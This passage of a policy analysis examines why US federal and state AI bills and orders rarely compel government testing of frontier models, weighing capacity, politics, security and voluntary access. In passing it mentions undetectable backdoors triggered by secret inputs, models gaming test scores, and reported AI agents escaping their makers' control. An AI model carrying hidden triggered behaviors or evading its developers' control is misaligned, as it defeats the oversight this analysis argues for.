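The difference from the UK is visible in published results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but this is still a weak record for the home government of both companies.

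States are even less equipped to test models. California sends its confidential summaries to an emergency-services office, and New York's AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. Neither office is a testing laboratory. State officials also lack the classified knowledge needed for some tests, such as those on nuclear weapons.

Lack of capacity therefore explains the state measures quite well. It also fits the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors would rely on private expertise, and Romney's bill, which would have had a small office write one test and let companies run it. Biden signed his order before the federal testing office existed.

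Funding doesn't fully explain why most instruments stop short of compelled testing, and a bigger budget doesn't automatically lead to it. S. 2938 has the most demanding testing program but provides no new money, while the UK institute has a bigger budget but also lacks direct regulatory powers.

A shortage of staff explains why officials don't run the tests themselves, but it doesn't explain why they let developers choose who does. New York already makes developers pay for its AI office, and it could also make them pay for an outside tester that the office picks.

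The shortage is also partly Congress's choice. In the summer of 2026 Representative Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could know exactly what the office would need. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, would have supported it. Transformer reported that a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million. Either way, Congress could have found the money, since $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

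### A store of weights as a target

The Congressional Research Service's warning about pooling sensitive model details applies even more to weights, because one break-in could expose every leading American model.

This is a good reason not to collect weights, but it hardly counts against testing, because a law could require developers to let government testers work on the developers' own servers.

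The administration also doesn't seem to regard federal agencies as the weak point in AI security. On June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum directing several agencies, including the NSA's AI Security Center, to help companies protect their data centers and AI technology. It is also meant to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". If that happens, the government will have to run frontier models securely whether or not it tests them.

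Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner evidently considered the risk acceptable, since only their two bills would transfer weights. Security concerns may explain why no other instrument reaches the sixth level of access, but not why the mandatory ones don't include the fifth.

### Tests that go out of date

Officials and supporters of private assessors both argue that the science of testing changes too fast for a statute. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of President Trump's AI task force, warned against regulating on the basis of "a static set of knowledge", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). King thinks that criteria written for today's models will soon be "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". King also argues that the model may stop being the right thing to regulate if customers greatly change its behavior after they receive it.

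Current tests can also miss what a model can do. As the Institute for Progress explains, a model's performance depends increasingly on the software and tools around it, so testers have to try many setups to find its highest level. A score alone can mislead them, because a model may pass by trying every possible answer or fail because the question was flawed. To tell the difference, testers may have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning. Nobody yet has a reliable way to find backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off.

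The Institute is more optimistic and expects that CAISI could use a finished set of tests for many years before major updates. That seems too hopeful for general tests of ability, which models tend to master quickly. It is more plausible for a test of whether a model can help a novice make a particular nerve agent, because the chemistry doesn't change.

The risk that rules will become outdated is a strong argument against a law that fixes a pass mark. But Congress can require access and leave the tests to experts, as Warner's bill does with a board at NIST. The FRONTIER Act also avoids fixed standards, by leaving the methods to licensed assessors. So the risk of outdated rules isn't a reason to prefer private assessors to government ones.

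Immature science can also be a reason to compel testing. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", in which rules made early may turn out to be useless, but by the time better evidence arrives it may be too late to act. Compelled testing eases this dilemma because it produces evidence without banning anything. S. 2938 follows this reasoning.

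### Lobbying, China and the president

Resistance from industry and its allies is the best-documented explanation. The California committee approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 before lawmakers cut the audits to reduce opposition. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the narrower bill, though the committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. In New York, Hochul replaced most of the RAISE Act after a similar campaign.

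Concern about competition with China has probably persuaded more politicians than complaints about paperwork. The argument is that Chinese companies may catch up if American ones have to wait for officials. Mehra compares compulsory disclosure to a race in which you "tie your shoelaces together at the starting line".

This is a serious objection to long delays, but a weak one to testing in general. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after weeks of government and private testing. Tests that run alongside a company's own final checks needn't delay a release. They could also help the United States compete, because officials can't know how far ahead American models are without measuring them.

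On September 13, 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. The next day President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He added that China's President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, according to Solender. Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before leaving for a six-week recess. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of compelled testing would have needed many Republicans to oppose the president.

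The administration is less united than that post suggests. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry more that oversight would slow companies down or reduce competition among them. The compromise so far is what Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

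Kupor and other officials argue that having outside auditors report to a company's board will be stricter than it sounds, because a company that misleads its investors about the auditors' findings may violate securities law. That is a real threat to a company that sells shares, but securities law protects investors. A company could comply by honestly telling them that its model is dangerous and profitable, without officials ever testing it.

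Developers have changed their position. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now supports the FRONTIER Act's audits and has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Anthropic supported SB 53. The public has also grown more anxious, according to the Associated Press, after reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control. Curi doubts that streamlining existing efforts without new laws will satisfy Americans.

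A company can support audits by a firm it hires without agreeing to government tests it can't refuse. Legislators also can't tell from public anxiety which remedy people want.

Politics doesn't fully explain why most instruments stop short of compelled testing. Lobbying removed audits, access to documents and limits on release from bills in California and New York, but none of those bills would have let officials run their own tests in the first place. Their sponsors may have left testing out because they expected a fight, but that is a guess. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously and still didn't give the auditor a right to test the model. If opposition were the only obstacle, Illinois would have been the easiest place to add one.

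### Why compel a company that agrees?

Leading companies already give CAISI their models before release. By October 2026 the Commerce Department had also run voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. A legislator could reasonably ask why Congress should spend months fighting over the power to compel testing when officials seem not to need it.

This explains Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord well. It probably also helps explain why the FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave the Secretary of Commerce no right to test, since CAISI can already ask to test models. It doesn't explain the state laws, because CAISI doesn't test models on behalf of California or New York.

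Voluntary access is least reliable when testing matters most. A company has little reason to refuse officials if its model did well in its own tests, but it has a reason to refuse if it has an alarming result, a launch date and a competitor close behind. It might also offer only two days of testing, on a version with the safeguards on. Access can be patchy even when a company cooperates. According to the Institute for Progress, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and hospitals, still didn't have Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected users.

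A company also needs to know what it is agreeing to. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its review framework. The White House had previewed the framework to selected companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the coalition's argument that secrecy helps the largest companies. A month before the coalition's request, five Democratic senators had complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

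Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 a year after the first CAISI agreements, so they wanted compelled testing even though developers could already agree to testing voluntarily. In September 2026 they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

### The case for compelled testing

The best argument for compelled testing is that nobody outside a company can check the company's own reported results. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. The model may be harmless, or the developer may have used a weak setup, left out a test with worse results, or been lucky. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The developer could honestly report that result even though a criminal who tried 1,000 times could expect about 50 successes.

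An auditor who reads the file can see that 20 attempts are too few, but someone has to rerun the test to find the real rate. Most of the mandatory instruments give no outsider the right to do that.

The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which federal researchers crash into walls before publishing the results. The comparison is helpful, but the car regulator can buy a car from a dealer, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's permission. Officials who subscribe to a chatbot get only the released version, with its safeguards. To learn as much about a model as the regulator learns about a car, officials need the developer's cooperation or a law.

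A right to test would be useful even if officials seldom used it. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, but the possibility of an audit makes people more careful with all of them. Similarly, a developer that knew CAISI might repeat its tests would have a reason to run them well. A careful company currently gains little from reporting honestly, because outsiders can't tell its report from a careless company's.

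A law requiring testing would also cover companies that would rather not take part, and it could give developers the deadlines and appeals that the voluntary system lacks. Compelled testing has a precedent in the European Union, whose AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

Opponents reasonably reply that the testers might not be independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others expect the arrangement to bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. CAISI had already stopped publishing its assessments, which led Senator Budd, a Republican, to write to two White House officials in June (Office of Senator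 Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Transformer reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. An administration that disliked one company could use compulsory tests to harass it while going easy on another.

That is a strong argument against giving the power to compel testing to an office that the White House can silence. It is weaker if the law requires officials to publish a summary and finish by a deadline. It also applies to the voluntary system, where the same officials test the same models in secret and developers have fewer rights. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would establish CAISI in statute, which would make the office harder to sideline or abolish but wouldn't let it compel anyone.

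### Which explanation covers the most cases?

The table counts an explanation when it plausibly helps explain why one of the nine instruments doesn't include compelled testing. An instrument can appear more than once.

| Explanation | Instruments it helps explain | Count | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | Executive Order 14110, SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315, FRONTIER Act, Romney's bill | 7 | S. 2938, which adds testing but no money |
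| Politics | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act, Executive Order 14409, White House accord | 5 | SB 315, which met little opposition |
| Limited legal power | Executive Order 14110, Executive Order 14409, White House accord | 3 | Romney's bill, which could have created the power |
| Availability of consent | Executive Order 14409, White House accord, FRONTIER Act | 3 | S. 2938, which came after the first agreements |
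| Immature science | SB 53, FRONTIER Act | 2 | S. 2938, which would test in order to learn |
| Danger of storing weights | None on its own | 0 | Warner's bill, which would transfer weights |

Capacity accounts for the most cases, with seven, but its lead is partly due to counting four state measures separately even though they have the same cause. The evidence that capacity was the reason in those four is mostly inferred from what state agencies are and do. The evidence for politics is more direct, at least for the loss of weaker duties such as audits.

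Lack of capacity didn't stop sponsors from writing the two bills that do include compelled testing, and political resistance is the most likely reason that neither has left committee. If these two bills are included, politics explains seven cases, as many as capacity does. Congress also sets CAISI's budget, so some of the missing federal capacity is a result of politics.
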